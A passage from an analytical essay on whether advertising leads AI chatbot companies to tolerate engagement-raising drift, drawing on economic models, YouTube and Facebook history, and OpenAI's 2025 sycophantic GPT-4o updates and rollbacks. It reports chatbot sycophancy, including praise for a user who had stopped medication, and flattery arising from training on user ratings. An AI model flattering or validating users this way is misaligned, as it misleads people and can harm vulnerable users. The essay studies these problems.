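| Model | What the company chooses | What users misjudge | Whether longer use earns more | Role of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihashi and Kim | Addictiveness | Nothing | Yes, if the service is free | They compete for people's time |
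| Acemoglu and colleagues | Ads and fees | How far to trust ads | No, time is fixed | One platform in the main version, several in an extension |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which answers carry ads | Nothing | Yes, if people read answers with ads | They give users somewhere else to go |
| Ji and colleagues | Quality, ads and prices | Nothing | Not separately | None |
| Cheng and Reshidi | How far answers lean towards the user's belief | Nothing, though they are unsure how reliable the chatbot is | Not directly | In the background, as a reason to look reliable |

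None of these models covers the kind of drift at issue here, in which users mistake a change to the service for better quality. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users see how addictive a service is before they join. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, naive users make a lasting mistake, but it is about the advertised product. Cheng and Reshidi's model comes closest because sycophantic answers protect the chatbot's reputation, but its users know the company's policy and draw correct conclusions from each answer.

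The models also treat the company's behaviour as a deliberate choice. Ichihashi and Kim consider the cost of making a service more addictive, but with a chatbot, making it less addictive may cost more. A company that would never have paid to make its chatbot flatter users might still leave accidental flattery in place if it has to pay for tests and staff to find and remove it.

### If users mistake the change for an improvement

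A small change to Ichihashi and Kim's example shows that a service can leave users worse off if they don't notice all of its addictiveness. In the original version, with a single free service and a person who has two hours to spare, the service can raise its addictiveness only to 0.31, because the person would refuse to join above that level, and nobody who joins ends up worse off than if they had stayed away. If the person notices only half of the addictiveness, the service can raise it to 0.61. The person then stays for 78 minutes instead of 60 and ends up 0.15 worse off than if they had never joined.

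A company that charges a flat price gains nothing from this. The difference between advertising and subscriptions is therefore greatest when users don't notice the change. It narrows if they believe the service has improved, because a subscription company can then charge more or keep customers longer.

| How users see the change | Effect on a flat subscription business | Effect on an ad-funded business |
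|---|---|---|
| They notice and dislike it | It loses customers or has to charge less | It gains time from those who stay and loses those who leave |
| They don't notice it | It pays for more computing and earns nothing extra | It gains if the ads earn more than the extra replies cost |
| They take it for an improvement | It can charge more or keep customers longer | It keeps more users, and they may also stay longer |

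Flattery in personal conversations probably belongs in the last row, since people often mistake it for fairness. If so, subscription companies also have a reason to tolerate the most appealing kind of drift. Advertising would matter more with people who will never pay, and for habits that people barely notice, such as a chatbot asking an unnecessary question.

The same mistake changes the other predictions about AI services. In Ji and colleagues' model, a company could make its answers seem better by adding flattery, which costs almost nothing, instead of using more computing power. Subscribers would pay for the apparent improvement, but advertisers might not, because flattery doesn't help a chatbot work out which shoes someone needs. If so, advertising would reward real quality more reliably than subscriptions do, the opposite of what critics expect. This depends on flattery having little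 effect on what people buy. If it made users more likely to trust an ad, advertisers would pay for it too.

Acemoglu and colleagues include a version of their model in which disappointing purchases gradually make naive users more sceptical, and an ad-heavy business becomes less likely. People will probably learn about drift much more slowly than about bad products. Someone who buys an uncomfortable mattress notices within days, but someone whose chatbot encouraged them not to apologise may never find out how an apology would have gone.

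### Whether rivals restrain drift or encourage it

Competition should discourage drift that users notice and dislike, because they can switch to another chatbot. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that as rivals improve, fewer people read answers that carry ads, so each ad earns less and the company should show fewer.

Part of that result depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the long-term advantage of ad-free answers grows as rivals get stronger. The advantage could also shrink. If users are likely to leave for a better chatbot next month whatever the company does, their future use is worth less to the company, and it may prefer to earn what it can now. The model also represents stronger rivals only as a more attractive alternative for users. They don't respond to the company's choices, whereas real rivals can copy a popular change within weeks.

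In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the effect of competition on addictive design depends on how scarce people's time is, and it isn't clear whether time is scarce in the case of chatbots. Most people could spend far more time with a chatbot than they do, which suggests that competition would restrain addictive design. But people may have only so many questions in a day. Companies would then compete for a nearly fixed amount of use, and each would have a reason to make its chatbot harder to leave.

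In the model, addictiveness also depends on how many services people use. It falls to zero if everyone can join only one, because companies then compete entirely on the value of joining. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations may become the only one a person uses. But this would discourage addictive design only if people could see how the chatbot would behave before committing to it, and drift happens afterwards.

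A limit on people's total time would not fully solve the problem. In the model, limiting the person in the example to 42 minutes a day would remove a single company's reason to make its service addictive. With two companies, no limit is enough, because they still compete for the minutes the limit allows. People also wouldn't adopt the limit voluntarily, because one person's restraint doesn't change how the companies behave.

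Competition looks most harmful when users mistake drift for an improvement. Ichihashi and Kim briefly consider a feature that makes a service more worth joining and increases the time people spend on it. If adding the feature costs money, rival companies add more of it than they would if they acted together, and users benefit. But companies respond only to what users believe, so if people wrongly think that flattery makes a chatbot better, the same competition would produce more flattery and leave them worse off. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024 in the models that companies sell to developers.

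## What happened on earlier services funded by advertising

YouTube and Facebook both changed how they chose what to show people, to keep them watching or taking part. Staff at both companies later warned that the new systems were spreading harmful material, and management took years to make even partial corrections. These episodes are the best-documented test of the third premise, that companies let the value of extra use affect whether they correct a change. But both companies made some corrections that reduced some kinds of use, and several of their refusals to make corrections had little to do with advertising.

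### YouTube's move to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube recommended the videos people were most likely to click on. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The system still counted the click as a success, as YouTube's engineering director, Cristos Goodrow, explained in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. On March 15, 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching, and views fell by about 20 percent in one day.

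YouTube had corrected a flaw that inflated its main measure of success. The correction also suited its business, because longer viewing leaves more room for ads. YouTube told video makers at the time that more viewing meant happier viewers and more opportunities for revenue. The assumption that more viewing means happier viewers fails when a service drifts.

YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and rebuilt its recommendation system to reach it. It met the goal in October 2016. *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Daily Herald, draws on accounts from more than 20 current and recent employees to describe what happened to people who raised concerns. Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer, suggested that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules but leave them on the site.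 YouTube rejected the idea in or before 2016 and adopted it in January 2019.

In February 2018, a video falsely claiming that survivors of a school shooting were actors reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff proposed limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources, and management refused. The person who described the refusal didn't know the reason, but said YouTube was trying to get people to watch more news at the time. A spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement first, and said that since 2017 its recommendations had also used a measure of "responsibility" based partly on viewer surveys.

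Some of YouTube's tolerance came from a wish to avoid liability, a motive a subscription service might share. According to a former executive, lawyers told employees who didn't work on moderation not to look for questionable videos, because knowing about them could weaken the company's legal protection.

In one case, paying people based on advertising was safer than paying them based on engagement. In October 2017 Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, proposed paying video makers by how many people watched and for how long, instead of by the ads on their videos. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside shocking videos, so those videos earn little. The new system would have removed that penalty. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan, partly because he feared it would trap people further in one-sided views, according to two people familiar with the discussion.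 A third said he rejected it because it would make payments too complicated.

### What YouTube gave up in 2019

During 2019 YouTube made more than 30 changes to reduce recommendations of what it calls borderline content, such as videos promoting false cures. It asked outside evaluators to judge videos, with up to nine opinions on each, and trained software to extend their judgements to the rest of the site. In the United States, the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 percent, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*.

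An outside study by Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, supports much of this. They collected more than eight million recommendations over 15 months, starting from over 1,000 news and information channels, and used software to estimate how many led to conspiracy videos. The share fell from almost 10 percent in late 2018 to a brief low of 3 percent in June 2019. But when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share rebounded after May, and by early 2020 it was only 40 percent lower than when YouTube announced its measures. They collected only recommendations shown to people who weren't logged in, so their results don't capture what YouTube suggested to regular users.

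YouTube says borderline videos made up a fraction of 1 percent of viewing in the United States, so removing all of them would have reduced watch time there by less than 1 percent. It also argues that these videos lose it money because many advertisers avoid them. When YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. If these figures are right, YouTube had little financial reason to delay the correction as long as it did, and it probably waited partly because it was reluctant to judge what people should watch.

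A chatbot company would find it harder to correct a change that pleased a large share of its users. YouTube tries to separate pleasure from value by asking people to rate videos from one to five stars and counting only the time they spend on videos they rate four or five. It admits that this fails for some subjects, because a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube responded by letting expert judgement overrule its measures of satisfaction on subjects such as news and medicine. People may also give five stars to a chatbot's flattering advice.

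### The time Facebook gave up

In late 2017 Facebook began showing fewer viral videos. In its results for that year, Facebook (2018) reported that its changes had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day. That was roughly 5 percent of all time on the site, according to WGBH's *We're spending less time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg says that's great* (2018), or about two minutes a day for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users.

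Facebook, which is funded by advertising, chose to reduce the time users spent on it, and its revenue kept growing. Michael Pachter, an analyst quoted in Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*, said that Facebook had reported much higher revenue per ad and better ads. Daily users also rose worldwide, although they fell in the United States and Canada for the first time.

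Facebook had business reasons as well as the ethical ones it gave in public. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents that described a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Staff feared that people who only watched videos would eventually stop using Facebook altogether. In a training video, one employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. Facebook accepted that people would spend less time on the app in the short term so that they would keep using it.

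### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would change its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where people spend most of their time on the service, to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Facebook measured success with points. A like earned one point, a reaction such as an angry face earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook adjusted these points for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post with ten likes and ten long, furious comments would earn 310.

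After the change to Facebook's feed, people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 found that the change had mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. That summer, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had become worse. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative.

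Staff proposed several fixes for this and for older problems with the feed. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) and *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describe some of the others.

| Proposed correction | Concern about it | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Stop favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares | It might reduce interactions | Made the change for health and civic posts in spring 2020, but did not extend it broadly |
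| Reduce the influence of people who share far more than others | It would affect the far right and far left most, and might hurt publishers with keen followers | Adopted it at a fifth of the proposed strength |
| Demote posts that users would call "bad for the world" | People opened Facebook less often | Adopted a weaker version |
| Demote posts that provoke hateful comments | It could punish publishers for what their followers wrote | Used it in groups but not on public pages |

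The first proposal shows most directly how a measure of use could block a correction. Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the proposal, presented it to Zuckerberg in 2020. She wrote in a memo that he was open to testing it more widely, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." By then, Facebook had evidence that the change reduced false content on health and civic subjects. In August 2021, three years after the surveys in which users complained, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

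In the third case, Facebook engineers trained software to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then tested two ways of showing fewer of them. The first version hid more of these posts but reduced the number of times people opened Facebook, and the team gave that drop in its summary as the reason for trying something else. The second version demoted more posts but each one less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce use, and it was approved. A spokesman said that Facebook never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may well be true, but an effect on use can be decisive even when it isn't the only consideration.

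Other decisions were about politics. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, called some efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic" and worried about unfairness to conservative publishers, according to people familiar with his comments. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, denied that political concerns or a drop in use had stopped the correction for hateful comments. Facebook would have faced much of the same political pressure without advertising.

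It is uncertain how much harm these decisions did. During the 2020 election, researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw much less political news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. But Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that the experiments had no substantive effect on political polarisation. Facebook's managers may have been right to doubt that less resharing would make people less hostile to their opponents. They still turned down changes that would have made feeds more accurate, partly because of how those changes would affect use.

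In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, according to Huamani and Ortutay in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The plaintiff had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers. The companies answered that their services can't be blamed for complex mental health problems. Both have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

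### Search advertising

Search is the oldest large advertising business online, and it doesn't depend on long visits. Google earns money when someone clicks an ad, and the click usually takes that person to another website. An hour spent on a results page would suggest that the search had failed. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, said in 2004 that the company wanted to send people to the right place as fast as possible.

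Google gains when people search more often, and a poor page of results can lead to another search. Emails from 2019 that became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google show that its managers understood this. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, warned that the company could easily raise the number of searches in ways that would be bad for users, such as turning off spelling correction. He argued against using that number as a target and worried that the search team was becoming too involved with advertising.

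The judge in that case also found in 2024 that a study Google ran in 2020 indicated the company could make search significantly worse without losing search revenue. The judge took this as evidence of monopoly power. A company with strong rivals would risk losing more revenue if it made its product worse.

When advertisers pay per click, a company therefore loses its reason to prolong a visit, but it still has a reason to tolerate answers that make people ask again. ChatGPT's advertisers increasingly pay this way. The chatbot equivalent of a missing spelling correction would be an answer that leaves out the one detail the user needs, then offers to provide it.

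### Streaming and games without ads

Netflix carried no ads until November 2022, but it had long played the next episode automatically. In 2017 Reed Hastings, then its chief executive, said its competition included sleep. Subscribers who watch little are more likely to cancel, so the company wanted viewing to become a habit.

Netflix also made a correction that reduced its income. In 2020 it began asking people who hadn't watched anything for a long time whether they wanted to keep paying, and it cancelled the accounts of those who didn't reply. Fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers had been inactive that long. Like YouTube's correction on borderline videos, this improved the company's reputation at a small cost.

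Games companies have gone at least as far to keep people playing and spending, without relying on advertising. World of Warcraft, which charges a monthly fee, gives players tasks they can repeat every day. Fortnite is free and earns most of its money by selling items such as costumes. In 2022 its maker, Epic Games, agreed to pay $245 million to settle US government charges that it had used confusing design to trick players into buying things. The World Health Organization lists gaming and gambling disorders in its classification of diseases but has no such entry for social media, although that may partly reflect how long researchers have studied each.

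Netflix and Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, had reason to encourage habitual use because it led to renewals or purchases. A chatbot company that sells subscriptions resembles Netflix, while a companion app that sells virtual gifts is closer to Fortnite. These examples don't show whether advertising would have made Netflix or Epic more tolerant of habits that served people badly.

### Hiding the ads

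*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how advertising affects people's use of Facebook. In the experiment, 1,810 Facebook users in the United States installed a browser extension on their computers. For the first six weeks, the extension only recorded what they did. For the next six, it hid most ads for some users and replaced other users' ads with ones Facebook had chosen for someone else. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

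Ads made up about 13 percent of what users saw on Facebook, or one item in eight. Hiding 82 percent of those ads increased time on Facebook by only 6 percent. Dividing 6 by 82 gives an elasticity of about 0.07, meaning that a 10 percent cut in ads would raise time by about 0.7 percent. A separate nine-year experiment, in which Facebook removed ads for a random 0.5 percent of its users, found a similar elasticity of 0.094.

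Poorly matched ads had a larger effect over time. After 19 weeks, people who saw ads meant for others were spending 13 percent less time on Facebook, a reduction of 1.7 minutes a day. The researchers suggest that well-matched ads benefit users as well as the company. Ben Thompson makes a similar argument about ChatGPT.

The experiment can't show whether advertising led Facebook to tolerate a worse feed. The extension hid ads after Facebook had chosen what to show, and Facebook still ranked posts for everyone as an ad-funded company would. The small effect of hiding ads therefore doesn't show that advertising has little influence on how much people use a service.

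The result does suggest that a company has easier ways to raise revenue than tolerating drift. If a service doubled its ad load and the elasticity was 0.1, people would spend about 10 percent less time on it but still see about 80 percent more ads. Drift that raised use by 5 percent would increase the number of ads they saw by only about 5 percent. This calculation stretches the result well beyond what the researchers tested, and the extra ads would probably sell for less, but the difference is large. However, more ads would also make each minute added by drift worth more, as with Microsoft's Copilot.

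### Ads or subscriptions for Facebook's users

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their estimates to simulate a Facebook that charged everyone the same subscription and carried no ads. Profits were about the same under the two models, but users were better off with advertising, mainly because people mind ads much less than they mind paying. In a simulation where people could choose between a free version with ads and a paid one without, only about 17 percent paid.

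The simulation first predicts how each person's use would change without ads. It then estimates how much Facebook is worth to that person, starting from the payment they would demand to give it up for four weeks. People usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the simulation multiplies that amount by 0.05. Someone who wants $100 to leave Facebook is assumed to be willing to pay $5 to use it. The simulation also accounts for Facebook becoming less useful to everyone when some people leave.

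That last effect makes subscriptions look worse for Facebook than they would for a chatbot. A social network loses much of its value if your friends won't pay, but a chatbot can answer your questions just as well even if nobody you know uses it. The amounts people demand may also be a poor measure of how much a service benefits them. Allcott (2019) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that they became happier and then put a lower value on it.

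The simulation's most important assumption for the question of drift is that the quality of what people see stays the same under both models. The researchers acknowledge this limit and cite their earlier work on how pursuing engagement can lead platforms to favour toxic posts. If advertising makes a company tolerate a worse service, the simulation leaves out that harm. Its result supports the access argument for ads, because many people would rather see ads than pay, but it can't show whether ads make companies more likely to tolerate drift.

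### Hiding toxic posts

In a related experiment, reported in *Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025), a similar browser extension hid toxic posts instead of ads on Facebook, X and YouTube. Time spent on Facebook fell by about 10 percent, and people moved some of that time to other sites. Removing toxic posts therefore reduced use by more than removing most of the ads increased it.

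A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts can hold people's attention while leaving them worse off, although the evidence on well-being was mixed. Together, the results support the view that a company may lose engagement if it cleans up its service. The loss would probably be smaller if its rivals did the same, because users would have fewer toxic sites to move to.

### How far the comparison carries to chatbots

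Facebook had far more money at stake than OpenAI does now. In 2020 it earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue from ads on Facebook and Instagram, or about $29 for each of its nearly three billion users. In 2026 OpenAI earned about $1 a year from ads for each free ChatGPT user. Showing someone another post also costs almost nothing, while generating a chatbot's reply costs more. Facebook's history is therefore a better guide to what OpenAI might do if it earned about $40 per free user, as it projects for 2030, than to what it is likely to do today.

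People also use feeds and chatbots differently. Someone scrolling through a feed is filling idle time and has no task to finish. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet can easily tell whether it worked and will be annoyed if it wastes their time. Search is a closer comparison for these uses. The comparison with feeds fits better when people talk to a chatbot for company or to go over a quarrel, though such conversations attract few ads.

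Facebook and YouTube rank other people's posts, so they had to consider who would lose if they corrected the ranking. Publishers complained, politicians suspected bias, and managers worried about free speech. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, so the company can make them less flattering without silencing anyone. One of the main reasons Facebook's executives gave for rejecting corrections therefore doesn't apply. The objections would come from users who liked the flattery, and they can cancel or leave.

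Engagement drift may be harder to find in a chatbot. YouTube could ask nine people to watch the same video, then stop recommending it and leave everything else alone. A chatbot's flattery can be spread in small amounts across millions of private conversations, and a reviewer may not know enough about the user to tell whether a reply is flattering. Correcting the flattery may also change the tone of answers that were fine. A company has more excuses for leaving a problem in place when it is hard to detect and risky to fix, whatever the company's source of income.

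The historical record is one-sided because much of it comes from leaked documents and unhappy employees, who are more likely to describe the corrections that managers refused than the ones they approved without argument. No comparable record exists for a subscription-funded social network of Facebook's size. Such a company would also have tracked how many people came back each day, and it might have refused some of the same corrections.

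## How OpenAI handled agreeable updates before it sold ads

In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT after a test in which people came back to it more often. It withdrew that version within days. But in August, after customers protested the loss of an older sycophantic model, it restored the model for paying users. OpenAI had no advertising revenue to protect in either case, though it may have hoped to earn some later.

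### The version called HH

The fullest account of the April update is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues couldn't see why the tracking mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

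That month Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, the default model. Engineers created many versions with slightly different training recipes and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. People preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

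This is the best evidence so far that a more agreeable chatbot can raise retention among ordinary users. But the update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which may be why people returned. OpenAI also hasn't published the size of the increase.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new version and judge how it feels. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check and thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

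The warning is vaguer in OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. It says some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was "slightly off". Both accounts may describe the same objections, since gushing praise is partly a matter of tone. But the difference matters, because a company has less excuse for overruling staff who have named the problem than for ignoring a vague unease.

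A few experts disliked the update, but its test results were good, and the accounts agree that OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) still listed who had authorised the release as an open question.

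### Withdrawal within days

OpenAI began releasing HH on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. ChatGPT told one person that a café selling soggy cereal "has potential". The Georgetown brief describes a more worrying case, in which a user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT told them it was proud of them.

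Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version. Free users had it by Tuesday, April 29, and Altman said paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

OpenAI withdrew HH only days after releasing it, even though HH had won on the company's own measure of retention. This counts against the claim that a company will always keep a change that raises use. But HH's flattery was crude enough for people to mock, so keeping it would have continued to embarrass the company. A milder version might have raised use without attracting much notice.

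### How the flattery got in

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, OpenAI explained that the update had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The employees who spoke to the Times similarly said that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

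The system prompt may have contributed too. According to the Georgetown brief, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. That would help explain why OpenAI could remove much of the flattery on Sunday night, before it replaced the model.

On either explanation, OpenAI could have released a flattering chatbot without anyone wanting one. The flattery could have arisen by accident during training, but it reached the public because OpenAI chose between versions partly by how people responded to them.

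A test for sycophancy might have caught the problem. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and related issues, but it hadn't made their work part of the launch process. It was still developing sycophancy tests, whereas Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI had been measuring daily use for two years before it was ready to measure sycophancy. After the rollback, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good.

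### The version that replaced it

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that it said gave "more balanced responses". But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI could have gone back further, but it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

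GG is a better example of engagement drift than HH because it came from a series of updates that had raised use without causing a scandal. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users chose between slightly different answers, and people inside the company credited the model with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. It is unknown how much of that growth came from flattery, since the model had also become more capable.

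OpenAI saw signs of trouble before it released HH. In March, Altman and other leaders got a stream of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the team that investigated misuse was searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and wasn't yet looking for psychological distress. OpenAI had anecdotes but couldn't tell how common such conversations were.

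OpenAI knew by the end of April that GG was too agreeable, but still made it the default. As far as anyone has reported, it did so to give better answers rather than to increase use. A company with no interest in engagement might have made the same choice for a few weeks. It is harder to explain why OpenAI took until August to switch to a clearly less validating default, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff were working on safety improvements in the meantime.

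### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025) said the company cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. But OpenAI also paid attention to whether people returned each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It said people would want to "subscribe for the long haul" if the chatbot helped them. OpenAI therefore linked retention to subscription income months before it sold ads.

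Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. The same day, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that users found the new model cold and compared it to an "overworked secretary". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes.

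Some people protested the removal of GPT-4o for reasons other than lost flattery. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a comment saying that the change had disrupted creative work and role-play. Many people also resented losing a familiar tool overnight, and would have done so whatever its tone.

Altman promised on August 8 to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. By August 12 all paying users had it. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the reversal to customers leaving. OpenAI later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

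OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for users who paid $20 a month, as Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* pointed out. Free users, the obvious audience for ads, didn't get it back. The reversal therefore looks much more like an attempt to keep subscribers, and gain a few, than one aimed mainly at pleasing a future advertising audience.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI did make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" for everyone, with small touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. If those tests were sound, a company can respond to complaints about coldness without undoing its earlier work to reduce sycophancy.

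*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbot interfaces, found that GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but still showed nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The researchers also tested both models in October through OpenAI's paid developer API and compared the results with a similar test from August. GPT-4o behaved much as before, but GPT-5's results had reversed. A good result at launch is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave a few months later.

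### Why GPT-4o finally went

In a livestream in late October 2025, Altman said that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. OpenAI was now knowingly selling access to a model that its chief executive considered harmful to some users. Unlike the users who received HH or GG by default, these customers had chosen the model. The remaining issue was largely how far a company should let adults choose a chatbot that may be bad for them.

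On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because only customers paying at least $20 a month had access. If 5 percent of ChatGPT's users were on those plans, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. Those customers also had to select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat.

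People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials inside OpenAI gave another reason, saying the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer alternatives. Keeping the model had also become more expensive, since a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harms involving ChatGPT users.

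More than 20,000 people signed petitions over GPT-4o's retirement, but OpenAI went ahead. In August, a protest had led the company to reverse its correction within days. By February, it had much less subscription income at risk and more to lose in court. According to OpenAI, business customers kept GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o four days after it began testing ads, but the timing is weak evidence about advertising's influence. By then GPT-4o was available only on plans without ads, so it earned OpenAI subscription income and no ad revenue.

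### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025 Turley sent OpenAI's employees an urgent message declaring a "Code Orange". He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. The message linked to a memo that listed goals, including raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

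Managers had linked a safer model to disappointing use and then set a target for use. OpenAI could have met that target by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate, and nothing in the reporting suggests the memo asked for more flattery. But under such a target, staff can argue for a more agreeable chatbot as a way to increase use, and anyone who objects has to explain how else the company will meet the target.

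ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If their number also rose by 5 percent, or 40 million, and 5 percent of the newcomers paid $20 a month, those subscribers would bring in $480 million a year. If a free user cost $5 a year to serve and a subscriber cost $60, OpenAI would keep about $170 million of that without showing ads. But new users may be less willing to pay than existing ones, and OpenAI would need about 2.7 percent of them to subscribe to break even.

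Altman went further on December 1, declaring a "code red" two weeks after Google released a widely praised model. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that his memo called for making ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personalised and able to handle a wider range of questions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman told staff to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising. OpenAI executives described the code red as a routine way to focus the company. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said it had declared code reds before, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

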